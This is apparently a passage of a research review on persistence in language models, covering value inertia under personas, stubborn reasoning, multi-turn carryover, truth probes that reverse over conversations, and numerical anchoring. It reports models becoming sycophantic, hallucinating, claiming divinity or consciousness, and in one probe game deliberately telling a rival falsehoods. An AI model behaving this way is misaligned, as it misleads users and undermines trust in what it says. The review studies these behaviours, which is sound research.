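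Each of these questions was asked without an earlier conversation, so the reasoning couldn't have carried over from one. In the dialogues in *Overcoming State Inertia*, by contrast, Phi-3.5-mini was told to give only the answer after thousands of tokens of step-by-step reasoning, and it did so in all 20 cases. The models and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that what the question requires matters more here than the pattern of the earlier conversation.

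### Values that a persona doesn't change

Moral judgements are another example of a tendency that comes from training. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) had seven models answer two psychological questionnaires while playing 200 randomly generated people, who differed in age, religion, occupation, country and other respects. The models answered on a six-point scale from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". On average, about 60% of a model's answers to a given question were the same.

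To measure this concentration, the researchers used

$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers across the six options. The index is 0 if the answers are spread evenly and 1 if they are all the same. It was 0.46 for questions about harm and 0.50 for those about fairness, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Adding a persona also shifted the distribution of answers least on harm and fairness.

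The models did adapt their answers to some details of a persona, but far more on some values than on others. In a separate analysis of three models, the average score for valuing tradition rose from 2.48 for personas with no religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had much less effect on universalism, a value similar to concern about harm and fairness. The researchers suggest that training for safety and fairness made values of this kind harder to change.

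Nothing earlier in the context favoured these values, so they must come from training. It is less certain that the models resist the personas. Real people of every religion and occupation mostly agree that hurting a defenceless animal is wrong, so a group of them would also have a high index on that question. The researchers also cite a correlation of about 0.99 between answers across three separate sets of 200 personas, but even a model that adapted perfectly to each persona would give similar averages for any two large random sets. A better test would compare each persona's answers with those of real people who fit the same description.

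### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Training can also lead a model to solve a problem the user didn't ask about. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence. In another case, a model interpreted the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo.

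The set contains 164 altered problems. To separate rigidity from misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues scored only replies whose opening paragraphs showed that the model had understood the changed conditions. On altered problems from the AIME competition, Qwen3-235B was right in 46.2% of these replies with thinking mode off and 24.1% with it on. On the puzzles, the figures were 74.2% and 38.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, scored about 70% on the puzzles in either mode.

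The prompt contained no earlier solution, so the familiar approach came from training. But once the model starts writing out that approach, its own text may strengthen it. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems to see which it was closer to. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning continued. Accuracy changed little until such paragraphs made up about 40% of the reasoning, and then fell sharply.

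This pattern could arise if a trained habit starts the model on a familiar solution and the text it has written then keeps it there. It could also arise if the model chose the wrong approach at the start and took many paragraphs to write it out. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations with counterfactual rollouts, by removing the paragraphs that follow the familiar solution, or replacing them with neutral ones, and checking whether new completions return to that solution as often as before.

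Extra instructions helped only partly. When Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typos and that it must follow the instructions, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.3% to between 38% and 45%. Limiting the reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised that score to 53.7% but lowered the score on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. The model needed long reasoning to solve the hard problems, but long reasoning also gave it more opportunity to disregard the changed conditions.

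### Redirecting a model when its activations jump

Lee and colleagues, whose term "cognitive inertia" covers both needless rechecking and this kind of rigidity, tried to detect the right moment to intervene. Their method measures how much a model's hidden state (its activations at one layer) changes from one token to the next. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, the relative change is

$$s_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

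A spike is a value far above the median. The researchers calibrated the threshold for each model on separate examples and used the layer where spikes stood out most clearly. They examined 151 spikes by hand and found that 72.8% marked ordinary transitions, such as the start of a calculation, so a spike alone is a poor reason to interrupt the model. The other 27.2% came with hesitation, repeated checking or similar signs of trouble.

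The method next checks whether the hidden state has reversed direction by comparing the latest change, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, with the previous one, $v_{t-1}$. It registers a "flip" if they point in nearly opposite directions. It then compares the current hidden state with those at earlier flips. If it closely resembles one of them, the method treats the model as stuck in a loop and inserts text beginning "Wait. This line of thinking is looping" into the reasoning. Otherwise, the inserted text begins "Wait. I am shifting my reasoning" and prompts the model to check the new direction against the problem.

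A flip may not indicate a conflict in the reasoning. If hidden states at successive tokens varied independently around a fixed average, the cosine similarity between successive changes would tend to be about −0.5, because a move away from the average is usually followed by a move back. One unusual token could produce the same pattern. Lee and colleagues set their threshold from the observed distribution of similarities, which reduces this problem but doesn't establish what a flip means.

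The intervention improved accuracy in most tests. On problems adapted from those of Jang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 48.1% to 54.6% while using about 14% fewer tokens. Qwen3-4B rose from 56.5% to 58.9% on the same problems but used slightly more tokens. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-4B rose from 70.7% to 77.3%, or two more of the 30 problems on average. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by about one percentage point.

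Stopping the reasoning at a spike when the model was confident about its next token worked much worse, reducing the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the altered problems to 33.1%. The model needed to continue reasoning, whether or not it changed direction.

Matching the message to the diagnosed problem may contribute little. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two messages, so that a looping model received the one about a new direction and vice versa, accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 54.6% for the correct messages, a difference well within the variation between runs. Earlier experiments found that a simple "Wait" can help models recover from mistakes in their own text. The most informative comparison would therefore insert the same messages equally often at random points, to show how much of the gain depends on inserting them at the spikes.

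## Does a framing carry over from one conversational turn to the next?

Simhi and colleagues measured carryover, in which a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next, for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. They ordered existing sets of questions by starting with a random question and repeatedly adding the most similar unused one, using text embeddings to measure similarity. They then put runs of neighbouring questions to Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and question set. Every conversation opened with a sample exchange, which for the refusal questions was a refusal. They coded the behaviour as present or absent by searching each reply for phrases such as "I can't". A manual check of 900 replies found coding errors in 6.5%.

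### Carryover as a Markov chain

For refusal, the two states of their Markov model, in which each turn depends only on the one before, are "refused" and "answered". On SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly unsafe requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal. After an answer, they answered again 67% of the time and refused 33% of the time. With refusal in the first row and column, the transition matrix is

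$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 \\ 0.33 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Tr}(T) = 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57$$

The trace (the sum of the diagonal) measures carryover. If the previous turn made no difference, both rows would be $(p, 1-p)$ and the trace would be 1. The excess over 1, $\lambda = 0.90 - 0.33 = 0.57$, is how much the previous turn changes the chance of refusal. The difference after $k$ turns is $\lambda^k$, so a refusal raises the chance of refusal by 57 percentage points one turn later, 32 points two turns later and 6 points five turns later.

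The table gives averages over the three models. The last column comes from conversations in which Simhi and colleagues put the questions in random order.

| Behaviour and question set | Chance after the behaviour occurred | Chance after it did not | Trace | Trace, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
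| Sycophancy, user hesitant but right | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 1.01 |

Refusal has by far the highest trace and hallucination the lowest. A high chance of repetition isn't enough to show carryover. Simhi and colleagues say that hallucinations reinforce later hallucinations on Natural Questions, where the models hallucinated 74% of the time after a hallucination. But the models also hallucinated 62% of the time after a correct answer, so most of the 74% reflects how hard the questions were.

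One error could plausibly lead to another. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that models learn from their training text that false statements tend to appear near each other, and it found that preceding false sentences affect what models predict next. In these conversations, however, earlier errors had at most a small effect on later ones.

The sycophancy figures depend partly on how the models worded their replies. When the user was hesitant but right, the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it contained no word of agreement, such as "yes" or "correct". A model that kept phrasing its replies the same way could therefore appear to carry over sycophancy. Two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 for sycophancy and between 1.02 and 1.14 for hallucination. The researchers didn't test these two models on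 refusal because the companies' own filters would have interfered.

### The angle between two behaviours

Simhi and colleagues also examined the activations of the three open models. At the first token of each reply, in a layer 85% of the way through the network, they recorded the residual stream. They averaged it over turns with the behaviour ($m_+$) and turns without it ($m_-$), then measured the angle between the two averages:

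$$\theta = \arccos \frac{m_+ \cdot m_-}{\lVert m_+ \rVert \, \lVert m_- \rVert}$$

The angle was 34° to 67° for refusal, 15° to 28° for sycophancy and 6° to 14° for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78).

They then measured how far the activations rotated from one turn to the next within the plane containing the two averages. The activations barely rotated when the behaviour stayed the same, and rotated by 77% of $\theta$ on average when it changed. Simhi and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a remnant of the previous state, and describe the model as caught in a "geometric trap".

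Carryover was strong on SORRY-Bench, where rotation was 94% complete, and weak on TriviaQA, where rotation was only about half complete. We would expect the opposite if incomplete rotation kept a behaviour in place. Borderline questions could explain the incomplete rotation without any influence from history. When neighbouring questions are similar, a model is most likely to switch between refusing and answering if both are borderline, and borderline questions should produce activations between the two averages.

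The correlation is also less informative than it looks, because the 18 points cluster by behaviour. It mostly reflects refusal scoring high on both measures and hallucination scoring low on both. Refusal is fairly uniform, whereas hallucination covers many kinds of mistake. Mixing them would bring the two averages closer and also make one turn a worse predictor of the next.

### Similar questions or shared history?

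The larger problem is that Simhi and colleagues deliberately placed similar questions next to each other. A model could ignore the conversation and still refuse every question about weapons and answer every question about tax. If the next question were on the same subject 80% of the time, this model would repeat its last behaviour 80% of the time. Its trace would be 1.6, higher than any value in the table, even though nothing carried over between turns. Similar questions would also explain why turns two and three steps back still helped to predict the models' behaviour, since the subject is easier to infer from several turns than from one.

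With the questions in random order, the average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover requires a coherent topic. But random order also stops neighbouring questions from sharing a subject or level of difficulty, so the trace of the imaginary model would also fall, to 1. The drop is therefore consistent with both explanations. The random-order result is more useful for estimating how much carryover remains when the questions are unrelated. This remaining carryover is probably a real effect of the conversation history, but it is small, and for refusal it is no larger than the variation between models.

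When the order was random, the angles hardly changed (Llama's on SORRY-Bench went from 67° to 69°), but the trace for refusal dropped almost to 1. This also counts against the geometric trap, because it shows that a wide angle between two behaviours is not enough to keep a model in either of them.

Simhi and colleagues ran a better test on Llama alone, using questions that had come up both after turns with the behaviour and after turns without it. In this test, the equivalent of the trace was 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 for the three models in the main experiment. For sycophancy, it was 1.20 when the user was hesitant and 1.13 when the user was confident, much closer to the values in the main experiment. So most of the apparent carryover of refusal may have come from the questions, and sycophancy may carry over at least as strongly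 as refusal.

These figures are rough. The test used only 200 questions per set, which made neighbouring questions less alike and may have weakened a real effect of history. But unless each question came up equally often after both kinds of turn, the more harmful questions would still have followed refusals more often, inflating the figures.

The experiments did not include the same questions asked in a new conversation, so we can't tell whether an earlier refusal made the models more likely to refuse or an earlier answer made them less likely to. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses such a baseline, defining a shift in belief as the change from a model's response with no context to its response after context has accumulated.

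The closest substitute is to count how often the model's behaviour differed on questions that came up in more than one conversation. Llama always chose the most probable token, so any difference on the same question was almost certainly due to the preceding turns. Its behaviour differed for 10% of repeated questions on SORRY-Bench, 16% on Do-Not-Answer and 33% when the user was hesitant but right. Earlier turns clearly affected some responses, but on the refusal questions the model usually behaved the same way regardless of them.

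### Taking the history away

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) compared requests with and without conversation history. An unrelated earlier refusal significantly lowered compliance in five of nine models and raised it in two, while answering a harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine. If behaviour simply carried over, answering one question should have made the models more willing to answer the next.

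Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of removing only the model's side of a conversation. They took 2,973 finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by only 0.027 on average, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming, probably because earlier drafts of the code were useful.

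Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than when the model got the whole task in one message. On average, 58% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing, 32% improved the result and 11% made it worse. Because the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, some would have improved on a second attempt anyway. In a control with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply still raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the conversation unchanged. The effect of replacing a reply was almost unrelated to how far the reply was from the end of the conversation. This doesn't fit a chain in which the latest turn matters most, although task success may behave differently from refusal.

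Errors can carry over in ordinary conversations too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model copied a distance setting from its UMAP code into the new program, where it caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. More generally, replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked at least as well as keeping them in full.

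*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents that attended more to matching positions in their own previous responses explored less. This is only an association, but it suggests one way a model might copy its earlier behaviour.

A proposal that the user has already rejected is a stricter test of persistence, because it should not affect what follows. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), proposing a change to a task and then rejecting it lowered the accuracy of eight models by an average of 8.06 percentage points. Neutral discussion that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so only about 3.6 points seem to come from the rejected proposal itself. Accuracy fell nearly as much (7.52 points) when a single message contained both the proposal and the rejection, so the models mostly had trouble working out which requirements still applied,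 not moving from one turn to the next.

### A truth direction that reverses

Simhi and colleagues compared every turn with the same two averages, which assumes that a direction in activation space means the same thing throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer to separate factual answers from false ones.

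A probe like this might learn which answer the model is expected to give instead of which answer is true. To prevent that, Lampinen and colleagues also trained it on conversations in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives wrong answers on purpose. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the factual answer and $a^-$ the false one, the margin score is

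$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \left[ \phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-) \right]$$

A question whose true answer scores 3 and whose false answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the same question adds −3. A negative total margin means the probe now gives the false answers higher scores overall than the true ones.

In one test conversation, the model comes to claim that it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. As each conversation went on, the margin for questions about its topic fell from positive to negative, while the margin for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern, falling from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

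Lampinen and colleagues presented the model's side of both conversations as Gemma's own earlier turns, although Gemma hadn't written them. A version of the consciousness conversation that Gemma did take part in gave similar results. The margin changed much less when the earlier turns showed the model writing a science-fiction story at the user's request, even if the story was about a language model becoming conscious. Mentioning an idea therefore mattered less than appearing to have spoken as someone who believed it. A smaller Gemma model with 4 billion parameters showed little change in either conversation, perhaps because it makes less use of context.

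### What a fixed probe can miss

A model whose margin has reversed may still distinguish true answers from false ones along another direction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with the ally, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either one.

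For a version of Gemma trained to play the game, the probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.006 in conversations with rivals, so it ranked the bits almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the second probe may have detected a copy of it rather than anything like a belief. Still, the experiment shows that a model can retain information even when a probe appears to show that it's gone.

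Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training reduces this ambiguity but may not remove it. The training included deliberate wrong answers, but not a character who sincerely believes in chakras. A next step would be to train a probe on several role-played conversations and test it on a new one. If the probe still separated true answers from false ones, the model would still be representing the truth, but in a different way.

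Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change inside the model. When they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, it made claims appropriate to the period, but a truth probe's scores for outdated beliefs moved only slightly towards true. The role still had some effect, since false claims the character would have believed scored higher than similar claims the character would have rejected.

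The results may differ mainly because a prompt assigns a role without committing the model to any particular claim, while the consciousness and chakra conversations contained many statements, apparently made by the model, on the topic of the test questions. This is a guess, since the studies also used different models. Sturgeon and colleagues also applied their probe to statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues examined the model's own answers. That probably isn't the main reason, since placing the statements in the model's turn had little effect.

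These results make it hard to interpret a fixed probe's score as a measure of persistence. If the score falls, the concept may have faded, or the model may now represent it along a different direction. Even if the score stays the same, the direction may have changed its meaning. Training a new probe at each stage doesn't solve the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a different system prompt and compared a new probe with one trained on the original prompt. Both were perfect in conversations with allies, but in conversations with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the original scored 0.986 on the same activations. It is safer to train one probe on varied contexts and check it at several points in the conversation, using questions whose answers are known. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) directly measures how far the truth direction turns when context is added.

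Steering has the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made Gemma more likely to answer no. The effect didn't reverse in the consciousness conversation, so testing a direction successfully in one long conversation doesn't show that it will work in another.

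### A trap or a role?

The evidence fits a model that follows the role suggested by the latest text better than one that stays in an earlier role. Lampinen and colleagues tested this most directly with a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. As the turns alternated, the margin swung with the side the model was playing. If earlier roles persisted, the model would have stayed on one side or moved slowly between them. The earlier turns remained in the context throughout, so the record of one role didn't stop the model from taking up the other.

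A model can still leave a role only partly. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its own earlier replies. The margin moved a long way back towards the factual answers but didn't become positive. The old claims were still in the context, and one exchange of criticism may not have been enough to outweigh them.

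*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring where replies fall along a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The paper concludes that position depends mostly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. The analysis doesn't fully support this, because it never used the previous position as a predictor. Messages within a conversation also resemble each other, so the latest one partly indicates what kind of conversation it is.

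The same study found that the further a role took Qwen3-32B from its assistant persona in one turn, the more often it gave harmful answers in the next (correlations were 0.39 to 0.52 across the models tested). This may not be carryover from the first turn. The instruction to play the role was in the system prompt, and if it stayed there for the second turn, the model was still following it.

A model can also seem stuck in a conversation because it keeps returning to its own habits. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model talked, their replies drifted towards a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic and even without assigned sides. When different models were paired, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed relatively little and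 drew its partners towards its own style, which included comments on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A partner with a different style therefore often drew a model away from the style it would otherwise have settled into.

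## Is numerical anchoring a form of persistence?

A long conversation contains many things that could influence the next reply. Anchoring experiments isolate one, an irrelevant number, and measure how far it shifts a later estimate. In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed each participant a spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The participants' median estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, according to *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025), which repeats the experiment with language models.

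The anchoring index compares the gap between the estimates with the gap between the anchors:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} = \frac{20}{55} \approx 0.36$$

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range for people at about 0.4 to 0.6. Duszenko's "sycophantic anchors" are different because they are sentences, not numbers.

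### Three explanations

Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring. The oldest explanation, insufficient adjustment, is that people start at the anchor, move towards a plausible value and stop too soon. If language models did the same, the anchor would act as a tentative answer, and its influence should shrink as the model reasons for longer. Anchoring would then be much like the persistence of an early answer.

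Strack and Mussweiler proposed another explanation, selective accessibility, in 1997. To judge whether the percentage is above or below 65, people think of facts that would fit a value near 65, and those facts still come to mind when they make their estimate. The equivalent in a model would be concepts that stay active after the comparison. These concepts should mainly affect estimates of related quantities, and warnings should have little effect because the activation is automatic.

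People may also take the anchor as a hint, which would explain anchoring without any persistence of an activated concept. Someone who hears "Is it more or less than 65%?" may assume that the questioner had a reason to mention 65. If a model treats the number as evidence, it should rely on the number when it has little other information, and ignore it when it can answer correctly without it or when the number is obviously random.

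The index can't decide between these explanations. Suppose a person would have answered $x$ without an anchor, and the anchor $a$ gets weight $w$:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-w)\,x + w\,a$$

The gap between the high and low estimates is then $w$ times the gap between the anchors, so the index equals $w$. Tversky and Kahneman's medians fit this formula with $w = 0.36$ and $x$ at about 34%. But $w$ could reflect either how far short the adjustment stopped or how much the person trusted the hint. Selective accessibility could also produce the same two medians.

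### Does the number act as a hint?

Anchoring depends heavily on what a model already knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that GPT-OSS 120B had an anchoring index of exactly 0 for questions about known facts and 0.90 to 1.01 for questions about invented quantities. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study didn't change this pattern, so it probably wasn't acting out an experiment it had read about. An index near 1 means the model roughly repeated the anchor, which Bose points out could be a rational use of the only information available. It would be less rational if the model had good reason to think the number was random.

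A model's confidence seems to affect its resistance to anchors more than its accuracy does. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that confident models can resist anchors even when they are wrong, while less confident models are susceptible even when accurate. This fits the weighted average above if a model that is surer of its own estimate gives the anchor less weight.

Some anchors are also good hints. Huang and colleagues wrote 60 questions in which a model first classifies a quantity as higher or lower than an anchor and then estimates it. The anchors lie between half and twice the true value. For example, avocado farms use 6.9 billion cubic metres of water each year, and the anchors for that question are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. Even without any information about the quantity, a model could get within a factor of two of the true value by repeating the anchor.

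Another 40 questions begin with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then ask for a quantity, such as a pelican's weight. GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 37% of the comparison questions and 13% of those with irrelevant statements. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 33% and 5%. This difference fits the hint explanation, but it also fits selective accessibility, because only the comparison questions ask the model to compare the anchor with the quantity. The two sets also used different questions and different thresholds for anchoring, and two very small models showed the opposite pattern.

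The best way to isolate the value of the hint is to keep the number the same and change where it comes from. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, designed such a test, in which the prompt attributes the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. The anchors are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the index uses logarithms so that large and small quantities count equally:

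$$\text{index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}} / \text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} / \text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

With a true value of 90 and anchors of 135 and 60, estimates of 105 and 70 give an index of about 0.5. A model that uses the anchor only as evidence should have a much higher index when the anchor comes from a reliable source than when it is random. Use of the anchor as evidence would not explain any effect of the random number.

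### From the number to the answer

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the pathways inside a model through which an irrelevant number affects its answer. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options: the correct value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. Each prompt begins with a sentence about a slot machine that shows one of the anchors. The control prompt replaces the anchor with a string of Xs of the same token length.

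The tests used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all four models, the average of the options, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, moved towards the anchor by between 2% and 20% of the range of options.

To study the cause, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number for each prompt. They used the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the correct option and for the option that matches the anchor:

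$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor})$$

The measure $m$ is the logarithm of the odds between the two options, so a lower $m$ means the anchor option has become more likely relative to the other. With high anchors, $m$ fell by 0.31 on average in the base Llama model, which corresponds to a drop of about a quarter in the odds. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model it fell by 7.10, which corresponds to the odds shrinking by a factor of more than a thousand.

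Larger drops in $m$ tended to go with larger shifts in the average estimate, but the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The measure also can't distinguish a shifted estimate from copying. A model with "49" in its recent context may favour the option "49" without changing its estimate of the quantity. If its estimate had shifted, nearby options should gain probability as well.

Owusu and colleagues then treated each model as a network. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks (which process each position separately), and its edges are the connections between them. For every edge, they used gradients to approximate how much $m$ would change if that edge carried its value from the anchored prompt instead of the control prompt. The highest-ranked edges form a circuit. To test the circuit, they kept its edges at their control values, gave all the others their anchored values, and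 measured how much of the anchor's effect disappeared:

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

If $m$ is 2.0 with the control prompt, 0.5 with the anchored prompt and 1.7 with the circuit kept, then $f$ is 0.8, and the circuit accounts for 80% of the effect.

The models used mostly the same connections (edges) for low and high anchors. When Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges for each, the two circuits shared 66–71% of their edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 5%. A circuit found with one kind of anchor also removed an average of 72–99% of the other kind's effect, depending on the model.

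The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared almost as many edges (64–66%), but their circuits were less interchangeable. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the model's own top 5% of edges accounted for 92% of the effect, while the instruction-tuned version's top 5% accounted for only 29%. For high anchors, the instruction-tuned version's edges worked well in the base model. These percentages are rough because some circuits of this size overshot the control value by a wide margin. Instruction tuning seems to change which connections matter most without creating an entirely new pathway.

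The overlap suggests that the model has a general mechanism for passing along whatever number the prompt contains, as we would expect if models copy the number or use it as a hint. It doesn't rule out selective accessibility, because the same attention heads could retrieve different facts after different anchors. The model answers with a single letter straight after the prompt, so the circuits show how it uses a number it can still read and provide little evidence about persistence.

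Huang and colleagues tried to locate the effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They added noise to important words in the prompt, then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time to see which brought back the original prediction. The anchor's position mattered only in layers before the middle of the network, and they concluded that anchoring is "shallow". But attention may already have copied the information to later positions by the middle layers, so that restoring the anchor's position could no longer help. Owusu and colleagues found that the depth varies by model, with anchoring relying on early layers in Llama but on middle and late layers in Qwen.

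One result suggests that anchoring is distinct from a model's attachment to its own first answer. In the comparison questions, the model wrote "Higher" or "Lower" before giving an estimate, but restoring the activations at that word had almost no effect. The evidence is limited because Huang and colleagues traced only six such questions.

### When behaviour and attribution disagree

Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% in six older and smaller models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, which gives an average estimate without sampling replies. The main analysis used other groups of countries, such as Asian or EU members of the United Nations, because the models might have read about the original question. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical difference between the high and low estimates was 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The human figure of 0.36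 comes from a single question, so the comparison is approximate.

The study also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. It divided the prompt into four fields: the scene with the wheel, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor itself. The other three fields can be present or absent in eight combinations $S$. The anchor's contribution to answer $i$, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in log-probability from adding the anchor to each combination:

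$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S} \left[\log P(i \mid S \text{ with anchor}) - \log P(i \mid S)\right]$$

Valencia-Clavijo averaged these values over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. The results often didn't match the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, raising the anchor usually raised the estimate but lowered the anchor's average contribution. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that a model's behaviour can show anchoring without the anchor contributing more.

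The way the study averages contributions could produce this mismatch by itself. Suppose changing the anchor from 10 to 65 adds 1 to the contribution for every answer above 50% and subtracts 1 for every answer below it. The estimate would rise sharply, but the average contribution wouldn't change. If the higher anchor instead added 1 for every answer, the average contribution would rise and the estimate would stay the same. The mismatch is therefore poor evidence that something other than the anchor moves the estimates. Attributing the average estimate to the four fields would give a fairer comparison.

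### Reasoning and instructions to ignore the number

If models anchor because they adjust too little, reasoning for longer should reduce anchoring. Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B (22% of all questions) and DeepSeek-R1 (25%). But GPT-4o's rate was only slightly higher, at 27%, and these models differ in many ways besides whether they reason.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same model and counting the reasoning tokens it used. The questions described managerial decisions, with answers on a fixed scale. Across seven models, answers shifted towards the anchor by an average of 16% of the scale. Thinking did not reliably reduce anchoring in any model, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no reasoning tokens to about 620 per answer. However, only five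 questions tested anchoring, and a few hundred tokens of reasoning is short by current standards.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five questions, but only by 1.5% of the scale on average, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The direction is still interesting because restating the anchor puts another copy of it in the context, which should have strengthened anchoring if it depended only on how active the number was.

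Reasoning helped in some price negotiations. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told a model acting as the seller to open with a price above its target, and in some runs they warned the buyer about this tactic. They scored the agreed price from the buyer's point of view. The table shows how far the buyer's score fell compared with negotiations where the seller had no such instruction. A fall of 0.40 means the price rose by 28% of the gap between the two sides' target prices.

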